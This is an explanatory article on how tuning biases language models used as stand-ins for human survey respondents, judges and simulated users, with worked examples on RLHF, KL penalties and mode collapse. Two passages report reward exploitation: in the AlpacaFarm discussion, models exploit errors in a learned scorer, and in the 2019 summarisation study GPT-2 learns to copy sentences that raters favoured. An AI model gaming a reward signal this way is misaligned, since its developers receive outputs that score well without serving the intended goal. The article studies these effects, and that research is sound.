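# How a language model's tuning can bias its use as a stand-in for human preferences

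## Language models as stand-ins for people, and how they are trained

A language model is a program that predicts text by assigning a probability to each word that could come next in a passage. Such models learn from enormous collections of human writing, which are full of opinions, votes, complaints and product reviews. Researchers have therefore started to ask models questions that they would otherwise ask people. A *preference proxy* is a language model whose answers replace people's own answers about what they prefer, believe or would choose.

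Most language models that researchers can easily access have had further training to turn them from text predictors into assistants. Their answers may reflect the many people who wrote the text they first learned from, or the much smaller group whose ratings and rules shaped the assistant. Telling the two apart requires knowing how a model produces an answer and how each stage of training changes the model.

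### Respondents, judges and simulated users

*Out of One, Many*, by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), is the best-known work on using language models as survey respondents. They wrote a short first-person backstory for each real participant in the American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters, giving details such as race, gender, age, party and churchgoing. GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, then completed a sentence about how that person voted. Argyle and colleagues called the result a *silicon sample*. They took the backstories from a real survey because people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of the electorate. With the right mix of backgrounds already provided by the survey, the model only has to predict each person's vote from their background.

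For the 2016 election, the silicon sample gave an average probability of 0.432 of a vote for Trump, compared with 0.477 among the human respondents. For 2020, it overestimated his support, giving 0.472 compared with 0.412. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested two ways of building such samples with a newer model, GPT 5.4, and both still diverged meaningfully from the human samples.

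A proxy can also act as a judge. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) defines pairwise judging as prompting a model to choose the better of two texts. For example, the judge might receive two summaries of the same news story and return the one it rates higher. Developers use these judgments to rank models and to train new ones. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues replaced crowd-workers with a pool of 13 simulated judges, which cut the price of a thousand comparisons from $300 to $12. The pool agreed with the majority of three human judges 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a fourth human. More recent figures look similar. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), a GPT-5-nano judge agreed with people on 62% to 80% of comparisons between answers to engineering and cookery questions, while people agreed with each other 69% of the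 time on engineering and 77% on cookery.

Finally, a model can stand in for a user whom an AI agent would otherwise have to interrupt. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a household robot that does tasks such as making a waffle for someone whose tastes it may not know. Before the robot asks the user a question, its software draws several guesses at the user's preferences, has a language model reply as a user with those preferences would, and works out whether the reply would improve the plan. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2023) had earlier tried models in this role in *Preference Proxies*.

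Simulated users also appear in the testing and training of agents, where a model plays, for instance, a service desk customer. A poor simulation can spoil the test. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes a simulated customer who volunteers a phone number before the agent asks for it, which removes the step the task was meant to test.

### From next-word probabilities to an answer

Language models predict *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. At each step the model computes $p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$, the probability of each possible next token given the text so far. In an example from Argyle and colleagues, a model might give "home" a high probability after "Can you come" and "bananas" a very low one, and changing "come" to "eat" reverses that. To write a longer text, the software draws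 a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors more probable tokens; at zero, the software always picks the most probable one.

A researcher can read an answer from the model's probabilities for the next words. For the 2016 vote, Argyle and colleagues ended the backstory with "In 2016, I voted for" and recorded the probability that each candidate's name would come next, treating variants such as "Donald" and "donald" as one answer. If a model puts 0.30 on one candidate, 0.20 on the other and the rest on words that don't answer the question, dropping the rest and rescaling gives 60% for the first candidate and 40% for the second.

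Alternatively, the researcher can run the same prompt many times, let the model write an answer each time, and count the answers. This needs no access to the probabilities and lets the model write out some reasoning first, but it takes more compute and adds sampling noise. The prompt can take two forms. In *answering as a person*, the model gives one respondent's answer at a time, and the researcher pools many of them. In *describing the distribution*, the model states directly what share of people would choose each option.

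Either way the researcher ends up with an *answer distribution*, the share that falls on each option, and has to compare it with the human one. A common measure is *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions:

$$TV(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i |P(i) - Q(i)|$$

If people split 60/40 on a question and the model splits 95/5, the two differences are 0.35 each, and the distance is half their sum, 0.35. This means 35 of every 100 simulated answers would have to change for the two distributions to match. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. It ignores the order of the options, so a shift from "strongly agree" to "agree" counts as much as a shift from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

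In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o 100 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys. When the model answered as one persona after another, the pooled answers were 0.46 from the human distribution on average. When it described the distribution instead, the distance was 0.22.

### What the proxy has to reproduce

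The model that splits 95/5 correctly identifies the majority view but badly misrepresents the spread of views. Whether that is a failure depends on what the model is used for. A pollster wants the spread, a developer choosing between two chatbots may need only the majority's choice, and the robot in the kitchen must predict what one particular person will do.

Dubois and colleagues found that a single GPT-4 prompt agreed with human majorities about as well as their pool of judges did, but its judgements hardly varied. A fresh judgement departed from the majority of three others 35% of the time for people and 10% of the time for the single prompt. Models that learned from human judgements improved up to a point and then got worse, as they began to exploit errors in the learned scoring. This decline never appeared with the single prompt as judge, so a developer who relied on it would have kept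 optimising for too long. To reproduce the decline, Dubois and colleagues had to vary the judges and flip a quarter of the verdicts at random.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, found that the better method can depend on the target. They had models predict how people would label texts, for example as hate speech or not. In 120 controlled comparisons, having the model describe the distribution of labels beat repeated sampling more than 90% of the time when the methods were scored on predicting disagreement between people, but only 28% of the time when they were scored on predicting the majority label.

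Matching the spread of human answers does not guarantee accurate predictions for individuals. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a thought experiment in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* If a set of simulated answers reproduces the human distribution perfectly, shuffling the answers among the people leaves the distribution unchanged but makes the individual predictions worthless. Conversely, predictions that are all too high by the same amount miss the distribution but still rank people correctly, and a modest amount of human data can correct the shift.

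The 60/40 question shows how accuracy on individuals can mislead when used alone. A model that assigns 60 yeses and 40 noes at random has a total variation distance of zero from the human distribution, and it matches people's actual answers 52% of the time on average ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$). A model that answers yes for everybody has a distance of 0.40 but matches 60% of the time, so it scores higher on accuracy even though it never gives the minority's answer.

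Argyle and colleagues did not claim that their method could simulate a specific individual. Others have since tried this with *digital twins*, models that receive a long record of one person's earlier answers and then predict new ones. In the largest test so far, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 pre-registered studies with 164 outcomes. Each twin had received its human's answers to more than 500 questions. They scored accuracy as one minus the average error, measured as a fraction of the answer scale. The twins reached 0.748, compared with 0.746 for demographics alone and 0.629 for random answers. Across participants, the correlation between a twin's answer and its human's averaged only 0.20, though this was higher than the 0.145 from demographics alone.

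*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a more favourable result for agents built from long interviews. Their accuracy on the General Social Survey, a US opinion survey, was 0.83 to 0.86 of the rate at which people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Agents built from demographics alone reached 0.74. Peng and colleagues point out that the interview study computed correlations across questions for each person, whereas they computed them across people for each question, which is a harder test and usually the one social scientists care about. They also note that the interview data are not public, so outsiders cannot check how far the interviews overlapped with the test questions. The interviews probably do help somewhat, but low average error is weak evidence that they do. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar problem with personality questionnaires, where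 many models stayed close to what one would predict for anybody.

### The stages of training

*Pretraining* comes first and uses by far the most data. Most of it is web pages, along with books, computer code, academic papers and encyclopedias. Barolo gives the example of Dolma, an open collection of three trillion tokens, 85% of it from the web archive Common Crawl. Training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, by minimising the average of $-\log p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$. If an opening continues one way in 60% of the documents and another way in 40%, the average is lowest when the model gives the two continuations probabilities of 60% and 40%, so training rewards matching the spread in the text. Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, calls the outcome a "mixture of voices". It reflects the judgement of everyone who wrote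 the text, weighted by how much they wrote, and of the developers who filtered it. The spread across documents can therefore differ greatly from the spread across people. The model at this point is a *base model*, and any further training makes it a *tuned model*.

*Instruction tuning* teaches the model to respond to requests. The standard account is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, to write good replies to about 13,000 prompts, which came from its customers and from the contractors themselves. The model still learns by imitation, but it now imitates a few dozen people writing as a helpful assistant should.

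*Preference tuning* replaces imitation with a score. For some 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's replies. Ouyang and colleagues used the rankings to train a *reward model*, which gives each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x, y)$. Its training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the reply that the rater preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ converts the difference in scores into a probability. The difference thus estimates the log odds that a rater would prefer one reply to the other. The language model then wrote replies to another 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) adjusted it to increase

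$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

on average. Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ the model as instruction tuning left it, so the second term is a penalty for drifting away from the earlier model, with $\beta$ setting its strength.

This can exaggerate a majority preference. Suppose 60% of raters prefer reply A to reply B, and the earlier model produced the two equally often. A perfectly fitted reward model scores A higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, and the objective reaches its maximum when the odds of A over B are $1.5^{1/\beta}$. That gives a 60/40 split, matching the raters, when $\beta = 1$, and about 98/2 when $\beta = 0.1$. Actual training may not reach the maximum, but for any $\beta$ below 1 it pushes the model toward a more lopsided split than the raters'.

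The raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values in general. Some later methods skip the reward model and train directly on the ranked pairs, and some take the rankings from a judge model, so that one stand-in for human preferences helps train another.

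The newest stage is *reinforcement learning on checkable tasks*, mainly mathematics and programming. The model is rewarded when a program verifies that its answer is right, so the reward reflects the judgement of whoever chose the problems and wrote the checks, rather than a rater's taste. As Ni and colleagues observe, these models train on tasks with a single correct answer. The training therefore assumes that such an answer exists, which suits arithmetic better than opinion.

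OLMo 2, a family of models whose makers released the data, code and copies saved during training, went through all four stages in this order. Other models skip some stages. Jang and colleagues note that the public description of Mistral-7B-v0.3 mentions instruction tuning but no reinforcement learning from human ratings. Most studies use commercial models, and Barolo notes that the companies behind them decide how much to reveal about the training data and usually keep the details private.

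## Why tuning is a rival explanation for a model's answers

Suppose that 60% of people answer yes to a survey question, and a tuned model answers yes to it 62% of the time. The model may have learned people's preferences from what they have written, in which case it has a fair chance of coming close on the next question too. But the raters or developers who tuned it may have taught it that answer, or the survey's published results may have been in its training data.

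Disagreement between the model and people is just as ambiguous. If the model splits 90/10 on a question where people are more evenly divided, tuning may have skewed a base model that had the balance about right. Or the skew may instead come from the text the base model learned from, perhaps because people on one side of the question write more.

The tuned model's answers alone cannot show whether tuning produced them. A 62/38 split could come from a base model that already split 62/38, or from one that split 90/10 before tuning happened to correct it. Researchers could distinguish these cases by putting the same questions to the base model. This would not rule out the possibility that the model is repeating published results, because the base model would most likely have learned them in pretraining. To rule that out, researchers need questions whose human answers nobody had published when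 the developer collected the training data.

Developers can teach a model a position with little data. OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior* tuned GPT-3 on a small set of texts that expressed chosen values, then compared the result with base GPT-3 and with control models tuned on a similar amount of text in a similar style. Three people rated each sample from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the intended position. The models tuned on the chosen values matched best, and the effect grew with model size. The comparison with the controls makes it unlikely that tuning on any text of similar length and style would have had the same effect.

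### When tuning is a confound

A *confound* is a factor that varies along with the one under study and could explain the result instead. Tuning is a confound when a study compares models of different generations. A newer model is usually larger, trained on more and later text, and tuned differently. If it matches people better, any of these differences could be the reason. The factors can also interact. In OpenAI's experiment, the larger models adopted the taught positions more strongly, so subtracting an effect of size would not isolate the effect of tuning.

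Tuning does not vary in a study of a single tuned model, so it is not a confound in this sense. It is still a second possible source of the answer, and the design cannot separate it from the first. Separating them requires a second model without the tuning, whereas researchers can repair a comparison across generations by choosing models that differ in fewer ways.

### The *Preference Proxies* study

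Both problems appear in the 2023 study by Verma and colleagues, who asked whether a model could answer questions that an AI agent would otherwise ask a person. They thought it might, because language models learn from human text and are further trained on human feedback. An answer could come from either source, and they did not design the study to tell the two apart.

They gave eight OpenAI models three scenarios in which a person knows less than a robot does. In the first, a rover searching for places it has to observe drives into a neighbouring grid cell and straight back. The model had to say whether a human watching from above would understand the detour. In the second, a robot tucks in its arms before moving so that it will not topple, which can look pointless to a lay user. In the third, a rescue commander chooses between two medical kits. The nearer one is heavier, but the commander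 can see only where the kits are and should therefore pick it. GPT-4 chose the farther kit and gave its lightness as a reason, though the prompt had asked it to imagine having only the view from above.

The other tests used Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and serve onion soup. Each model listed seven sub-tasks that a human player might think reasonable for the team, first for the game in general and then for three kitchen layouts, including one in which neither player can serve a soup alone. Verma and colleagues counted how many items matched a list that earlier researchers had used in training game-playing agents. The table gives the totals.

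| Model | Robot scenarios matched (of 3) | Sub-tasks matched, three layouts (of 21) | Sub-tasks matched, general game (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| text-babbage-001 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| text-curie-001 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| text-davinci-001 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| text-davinci-002 | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| text-davinci-003 | 2 | 11 | 3 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| GPT-4 | 2 | 11 | 5 |

All eight models had been tuned. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of models it has withdrawn or plans to withdraw, puts the six whose names begin with "text-" under the heading "InstructGPT models". It lists gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 as chat models without describing their training. However, OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* equates GPT-3.5 Turbo with the ChatGPT service it sold to developers, and Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and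 Human Feedback*, describe ChatGPT as heavily dependent on human-labelled data. GPT-4 answered as a chat assistant, which a model learns to do through some kind of tuning.

Verma and colleagues concluded that newer models do better on the robot scenarios. In the Overcooked layouts, the improvement stops at text-davinci-002, as they partly acknowledge. The reasons for the earlier improvement are hard to separate. Among the four models ending in 001, matches rise with size, from 0 for the smallest to 7 for the largest. Matches rise again, from 7 to 12, between text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* classes the first as GPT-3 and the second as GPT-3.5, so the underlying model changed along with whatever changed in the tuning.

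Verma and colleagues also recruited 17 people with varying experience of Overcooked. They watched one-minute videos of the game, wrote their own lists of sub-tasks, and then compared them with a list from an "unknown source", which was GPT-4. On average, they rated the agreement between the two lists at 3.8 ± 0.7 out of 5. Their average rating was 3.5 when asked whether a human had written the other list, but the answers varied so much that Verma and colleagues drew no conclusion.

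The agreement rating of 3.8 is hard to interpret because nobody rated a list by another participant, or by any model except GPT-4. A second test, which checked whether at least one participant had listed the same sub-task, was lenient, and GPT-4 and text-davinci-001 both scored seven out of seven. Presentation may also have raised the agreement rating, since GPT-4's lists were typically longer, more structured and more impressively written than participants' own. Raters in preference tuning may reward that kind of polish because they choose between whole replies.

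The study supports the claim that GPT-4 could draft a list of sub-tasks that participants found broadly similar to their own, and someone building a game-playing agent might use such a list as a first guess. Verma and colleagues call the models a reasonable proxy for human preferences but warn against treating them as a substitute. The results cannot show whether a model that had only learned to predict human text would have done as well, or whether tuning helped or hurt, because the study did not test any base model, including GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2. Base models were available at the time, since OpenAI sold the untuned ada, babbage, curie and davinci until January 4, 2024, and davinci cost the same $20 per million tokens as text-davinci-001.

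The other rival explanation, that the models were repeating published results, is easier to assess. The expected answers to the robot scenarios came from papers published in 2015 and 2017, which may well have been in the models' training data. The Overcooked list came from a 2023 paper. People were already using text-davinci-002 in 2022, so its training data is unlikely to have included that list, yet no model matched more of the layout sub-tasks. GPT-4 mistakenly included chopping the onions, which players do in the commercial game but not in the version the prompt described. This suggests that pretraining contributed to its answer, since a rater is unlikely to have taught it that step. But this is only one line of one answer, and testing a base model would have provided much better evidence.

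### Whose preferences enter

Tuning relies on human raters, so it might bring a model closer to the public, depending on who the raters are and what the developer asks of them. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired raters through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. The selection favoured candidates who agreed with the OpenAI researchers about which texts were sensitive and which replies were best, with a soft cut-off at 75% agreement.

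Nineteen of the roughly 40 contractors answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, none was over 64, and nearly 90% had a university degree. These respondents are not representative of American voters.

The contractors' choices also depended on their instructions. They put helpfulness to the user first when producing the training data, but OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the standard for a preferred answer changed during the project. The researchers had also asked them to reward humility about what one can know. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions, such as what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin. If the model answered a survey in place of people, this hedging could be mistaken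 for public indecision.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that customers also influenced the tuning, because most of the prompts came from them. They also note that, for most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which tilted the group toward people in the employees' networks.

An earlier OpenAI project shows how a rater's shortcut can end up in a model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tuned GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. The preference tuning used about 60,000 choices by workers hired through Scale AI, who picked the best of four summaries each time.

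The tuned model learned to copy sentences from the text it was summarizing. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), tuning raised the share of summary sentences copied straight from the source from about 4% to 71% for Reddit posts and from about 8% to 98% for news articles. The raters preferred the tuned model's summaries to ones written by people for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. They also preferred summaries produced by a crude rule that copied the first three sentences of the text.

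The researchers disagreed with the raters. They thought the human summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better. They had told the raters to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy, but had given no instruction about copying. Copying is an easy way to be accurate. In a check of 30 news summaries from each model, 29 from the tuned model were accurate, compared with 6 from the untuned one. Ziegler and colleagues point out that this does not explain why raters marked down the human summaries. They suspect that some raters wanted to work fast and used copying as a quick test of quality. When choosing between four Reddit summaries, researchers agreed with the raters 46% of the time and with each other about 60% of the time. Guessing would give 25% agreement.

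Tuning is a reasonable explanation for the copied sentences in GPT-2's summaries, because Ziegler and colleagues ran the same model before and after tuning. Someone who had only the tuned model and used it as a proxy for readers might have concluded that readers like summaries made of copied sentences.

Some models called GPT-2 have been tuned. Ziegler and colleagues also released tuned versions of a smaller GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, alongside their code, so a researcher who wants an untuned GPT-2 for comparison has to check which file they have loaded.

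### Circular validation of judges

Researchers usually defend a judge model by showing that it agrees with people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites the best-known figure, from a study by Zheng, in which strong judges reached over 80% agreement with human preferences on general chat tasks. Such figures are useful, but they can be circular. If a judge has had preference tuning on raters' choices between chatbot replies, and the researcher checks it against similar raters choosing between similar replies, high agreement shows that the judge has learned how such raters choose. Its score then includes credit for copying any shortcuts the two groups of raters share.

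A judge tuned on the raters' choices among the 2019 summaries would have favoured copying, and checking it against the same raters would have made it look right. For this reason, Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model using the people who trained it.

A closed loop, in which a model is trained and scored against the same source, can be legitimate if the researcher wants one. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains judges on the choices of one "gold-standard" judge and scores them by their agreement with it. This keeps the target consistent throughout an experiment on training methods, but the score would be misleading as evidence about people.

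Testing with new raters only partly solves the problem. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the groups they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of the group left out 69.6%. Raters from the same suppliers who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters. This is decent evidence that the models had learned more than the quirks of a few individuals. But neither test would detect a habit shared by the whole workforce, and copying may have been such a habit.

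A better check uses people from the population that the judge is supposed to represent. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) checked a judge of argument quality against 288 people recruited through Prolific, a site for finding study participants. The judge agreed with the majority 72.0% of the time. In comparisons that left out one person at a time, the judge matched the remaining people at least as well as the omitted person did 84.1% of the time. The paper limits its conclusion to that topic and that judge, which seems right. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that judges' preferences differ from people's in ways that depend on the dataset. Sometimes citations swayed both alike, and sometimes the judges responded to superficial features such as a reply's length. Even a good match with new people doesn't show where the judge's preferences came from.

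The human choices themselves may also be unreliable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often give a rating without having a settled view. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A judge that had matched the original majority would have looked wrong on many of these. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better. The problem is worse for contested questions of value, which opinion researchers often want to study.

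### Reading a tuning record

Researchers need to know what tuning a model had before they can blame a particular kind for its answers. This is easy to get wrong, as happened with text-davinci-002, one of the eight models in the *Preference Proxies* study. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, described how confident and repetitive the model's answers were. The original title gave reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the cause, but the post's author then learned that the model had not had RLHF. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, the author recalls discussing behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months without anyone objecting.

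OpenAI had said in two published sentences that the models it sold used the same human feedback but a "similar but slightly different" training method. It later disclosed that text-davinci-002 had learned by imitating human-written examples and model outputs that raters had given the top score, 7 out of 7. Jan Leike, an OpenAI researcher, added that these outputs came from a mix of earlier models, with probably very few from base models. OpenAI did not say how it had trained those earlier models, but if any had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have acquired its tendencies by imitating its outputs.

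The comparison with an untuned model was also confounded. The natural choice was davinci, a GPT-3 model, but Microsoft lists text-davinci-002 under GPT-3.5, so the two differed in more than tuning. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* later found that answers narrowed more in text-davinci-002 than in models that had been through RLHF, some of which gave more varied answers than base models. The original observations about text-davinci-002 held up, but RLHF was no longer a good explanation for them.

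Lambert and colleagues propose questions about the data, the model and the optimisation behind a reward model, and note that developers have rarely released reward models or evaluated them rigorously. For a study that uses a preference proxy, the useful questions are these:

- Exactly which version answered, and when? Names are a poor guide. According to OpenAI's *davinci-002*, that model has no training in following instructions, while text-davinci-002 is a tuned model.
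- Which base model did the developer start from, and which stages of tuning followed?
- Who wrote the examples and rated the replies, how did the developer choose them, and what did their instructions tell them to reward?
- Did the training prompts cover the topics that the study asks about?
- Did other models write or rate any of the training examples, and what tuning had those models had?
- Did the developer set out to teach particular positions, or to make the model avoid taking any?

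Developers often won't say how they tuned a model. When OpenAI announced gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which replaced the InstructGPT series, it said only that the model was "trained similarly to text-davinci-003". In such cases, researchers should quote whatever the developer has said, describe the model as tuned by an undisclosed method, and avoid attributing a result to RLHF or any other stage. To make claims about what tuning does, they need a model whose training is openly documented, such as OLMo 2. Researchers who only want usable answers can check the model's answers against new human data without knowing how it was tuned, but they have to repeat the check when the model changes. They should also save the raw answers because the developer may withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with all six "text-" models in January 2024.

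## How tuning changes the answers a model gives

Tuning can make a model's answers differ from people's by concentrating them on the most common option, shifting them toward what raters approve of, giving them an assistant's outlook, or bringing out habits of reasoning that the base model did not show. Each change affects the distribution of answers differently, so it helps to work out what each effect would look like before running a study.

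### Narrowing through rewards

In preference tuning without the penalty for drifting from the earlier model, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out, maximising the reward makes the distribution collapse. With the penalty, the best attainable distribution is

$$p(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_{\text{base}}(y)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

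Here $y$ is a possible answer to a given question, $p_{\text{base}}(y)$ is its probability before preference tuning, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. $Z$ is the sum of $p_{\text{base}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The formula follows from rewriting the training objective as $\beta \log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model's current distribution from $p$. This divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the objective peaks at $p$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses the same formula to derive one of the methods that skip the reward model, so that method has the same optimum. In that paper, the starting point is usually the instruction-tuned model, so the rewards act on top of the effects of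 instruction tuning.

$Z$ cancels when we compare two answers, so the tuned model's odds of giving the first rather than the second are the base model's odds multiplied by $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$, where $\Delta r$ is the first answer's reward minus the second's.

In the earlier example, the model produced the two replies equally often before preference tuning. Suppose instead that people and the base model both split 60/40 on a question, and that 60% of raters prefer the majority answer. The reward gap is still $\ln 1.5$, about 0.41. When $\beta$ is 1, the tuned odds are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so the tuned model gives the majority answer 69% of the time. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds are $1.5 \times 1.5^{10}$, about 86 to 1, and the model gives the majority answer 98.9% of the time. The total variation distance between the model's answers and people's rises from 0 before tuning to 0.09 when $\beta$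 is 1 and 0.39 when $\beta$ is 0.1. This happens without anyone making a mistake, because the majority's preference counts twice, once through the text and again through the ratings. Only an infinitely strong penalty would keep the split at 60/40.

Tuning can also overcorrect a base model. If the base model had the split backwards, at 40/60, tuning with the same raters would move it to 50/50 with $\beta = 1$ and to 97/3 with $\beta = 0.1$. A study that scored only the majority answer would count the second result as an improvement, although the model's distance from the human split would have grown from 0.20 to 0.37.

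The calculation assumes that the reward model is accurate and that training reaches the optimum, though it may not. If the raters never compared answers to questions like the one in the survey, the reward depends on how the reward model generalises from other prompts. The formula gives the direction in which tuning pushes a model's answers, but researchers have to measure how much a particular model's answers changed.

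GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, found that models often lose variety because the training objective itself favours a narrow range of answers, even with unlimited compute, good data and perfect optimisation. With $\beta = 0.001$, a value they describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as one that started out equally probable. Values of $\beta$ are comparable only between systems that score rewards on the same scale. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly concludes that the pressure towards narrow answers comes from maximising expected reward, and that the penalty opposes this pressure.

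The penalty also determines which answer the tuned model favours when the base model and the raters disagree. If the base model favours A by 70/30 and 60% of raters favour B, the tuned model favours B once $\beta$ falls below about 0.48. Two developers with the same base model and the same ratings could therefore get opposite majorities by using different values of $\beta$.

Checkable tasks are different because every correct answer usually earns the same reward. GX-Chen and colleagues show that, when rewards are equal, the optimum keeps the base model's ratio between the probabilities of correct answers, so an answer that was 15 times as likely as another stays 15 times as likely. This result gives no direct reason to expect training on mathematics to change how a model divides its answers to an opinion question. The training might still change that division indirectly, because it alters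 the same parameters that produce the survey answers.

Raters may add to the narrowing by favouring familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested this on HelpSteer, a collection of rated replies. They took 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and computed how probable each reply was under a base model. The more probable reply tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated weight on familiarity, $\alpha$, was 0.57 ± 0.07 with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 with that of GLM 4.5. Adding $\alpha \log p_{\text{base}}(y)$ to the reward changes the optimum to

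$$p(y) \propto p_{\text{base}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, \exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}(y)$ is the reward apart from familiarity. Because the exponent on $p_{\text{base}}$ exceeds 1, tuning favours the base model's commonest answers even when raters see no difference in merit. If $\alpha$ were twice $\beta$, the exponent would be 3, and a 60/40 split would become 77/23.

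Matching replies on correctness does not rule out other explanations. A reply that is more probable under a base model may also be clearer, which would be a good reason to call it more helpful. The sharpening would occur either way, because it requires only that reward rises with probability. It is more doubtful that a preference for familiar wording in whole replies carries over to a choice between "agree" and "disagree".

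### Narrowing without a reward

Instruction tuning can also narrow a model's answers, even though it has no reward to maximise. Like pretraining, it teaches the model to match the mix of text in its examples, but a few dozen people following the same guidelines will produce a much narrower mix than the web does. If each prompt has only one reply, the examples also show no variation for that prompt, even when many replies would be acceptable. A model that fits such examples too closely will put nearly all its probability on one reply.

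*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how supervised training of this kind makes a model spread its probability to cover the new target, which takes probability away from its earlier behaviour. Reinforcement learning can, in principle, move the model toward high-reward outputs and leave the earlier behaviour alone. The textbook is discussing forgetting, but the point also applies when a model stands in for people, because instruction tuning could displace the variety of voices in the base model.

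When Jang and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models to choose evenly among options, more than 94% of calls returned the same one. On some prompts, the leading option was more than a million times as likely as its rival (a gap of over 14 nats, or natural-log units). Raising the temperature to 2 would halve the gap in nats but still leave odds of about 1,000 to 1. Jang and colleagues link this concentration on one option to tuning aimed at following instructions.

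Tuning does not always narrow the range of answers a model gives. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models' answers are sometimes more varied than the distribution they should match, depending on the model and the dataset. It also cites evidence that variety falls most during instruction tuning in some model families and during preference tuning in others.

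Where tuning narrows the range of answers a model gives, and the raters have not favoured a different answer, the tuned model should give the base model's most common answer even more often. The errors should be largest on questions that divide people fairly closely, because a 95/5 split cannot narrow much further.

### What raters approve of

Raters choose the reply they think an assistant should give. Their choices are therefore normative judgments about what people should do or say, whereas researchers who use a model as a proxy often want a descriptive account of what people actually do or believe.

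Suppose 40% of drivers sometimes read messages at the wheel, and a base model writing as a driver admits to it 40% of the time. Raters then compare "I sometimes read messages while driving" with "I never do", and 90% choose the second, including many who read messages themselves. Tuning on these ratings with $\beta = 1$ multiplies the odds of "never" by 9, from 1.5 to 13.5, so the share admitting to the habit falls from 40% to 7%. The raters were honest about what they endorse, but it would be a mistake to read the tuned model's answer as a measure of what drivers do.

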